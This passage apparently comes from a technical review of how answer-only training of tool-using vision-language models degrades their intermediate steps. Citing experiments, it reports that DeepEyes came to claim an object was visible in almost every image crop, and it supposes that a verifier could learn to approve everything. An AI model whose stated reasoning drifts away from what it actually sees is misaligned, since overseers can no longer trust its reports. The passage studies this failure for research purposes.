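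In one of their examples, the module wrongly gave "yes" a probability of only 0.30 for the laptop, and tuning raised it to 0.99. But the same training can teach a wrong answer. Suppose that in another photograph only the chair is plastic, and the module gives 0.30 for the laptop and 0.60 for the chair. The probability of "yes" for the whole question is then 0.72. A small increase in the laptop's probability raises this by 0.4 times as much, and a small increase in the chair's raises it by 0.7 times as much. Training on the answer "yes" therefore raises both, although the laptop isn't plastic. Only training on other questions can correct this, as in a module network.

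Drift is probably slower here, because the modules start out competent and Wan and colleagues adjust only some of their weights. There is also some evidence that the tuned modules learn reusable skills. InternVL1.5 gained 4.1 points on Open Images after tuning on GQA inside programs, compared with 1.7 points when it was tuned and tested on whole questions. But Wan and colleagues didn't measure how often the intermediate answers were right before and after tuning.

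Another of their experiments suggests that wrong programs do some harm. When they corrupted half of the training programs by changing a module or its input, the gain on NLVR2 fell from 8.2 points to 4.2. Training on about 8,000 uncorrupted long programs, a tenth of the training set, had given a gain of 4.7 points.

### A model that stops looking at the crop

The clearest measurements of drift under answer-only training come from a simpler design, in which a single model can crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering. Fixed code crops the image, and the model is supposed to read the result.

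Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether it does. They replaced the model's first crop with one that contained the object in question, or with a random one that didn't, and checked whether the model's next statement correctly said that the object was there. FaithTwI is their own model:

| Model | Denied an object that was there | Claimed an object that wasn't | Correct overall |
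|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes's output said the object was visible in almost every crop, so these statements carried almost no information. Zhao and colleagues repeated its training to find out how this developed. During training, false statements that the object was visible rose from 51.7% to 100%, while accuracy without the crop tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. As the model learned to answer from the whole image, it needed the crops less, and the reward for right answers no longer depended on reading them correctly. The three existing models used the tool on more than 94% of questions, but it improved their accuracy by at most 3.0 points.

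*CodeV* tried to fix an earlier step, the cropping of the image. Among correct answers, only 57% from DeepEyes and 43% from PixelReasoner came with a crop that contained the object, as judged by a language model. CodeV's training therefore rewards useful crops as well as right answers. This made the crops much better but didn't make the next step faithful, since the table shows that CodeV usually denied seeing what the crops contained.

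Zhao and colleagues changed the training questions instead. They keep a question only if the correct crop currently helps the model:

`accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ`

Here δ is the minimum improvement in accuracy that the crop must provide. A question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time without the crop and 90% with it is useful. Once the model reaches 88% without the crop, it can learn little about reading crops from that question, which can drop out. Training also included questions with hidden evidence, which the model should decline to answer, so some of the improvement may come from direct practice at noticing that something is missing. When FaithTwI used its own crops, it still claimed to see the object in 18.2% of the crops that missed it.

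These experiments concern one model and one tool. Other systems train several components together and call them planner, retriever or verifier. If the final answer is their only reward, the same incentive applies, and a verifier could learn to approve everything, as DeepEyes learned to treat every crop as containing the object. There is little evidence on whether this happens, because you can't tell from a system's accuracy. To find out, someone would have to give the verifier plans known to be wrong and count how many it rejects.
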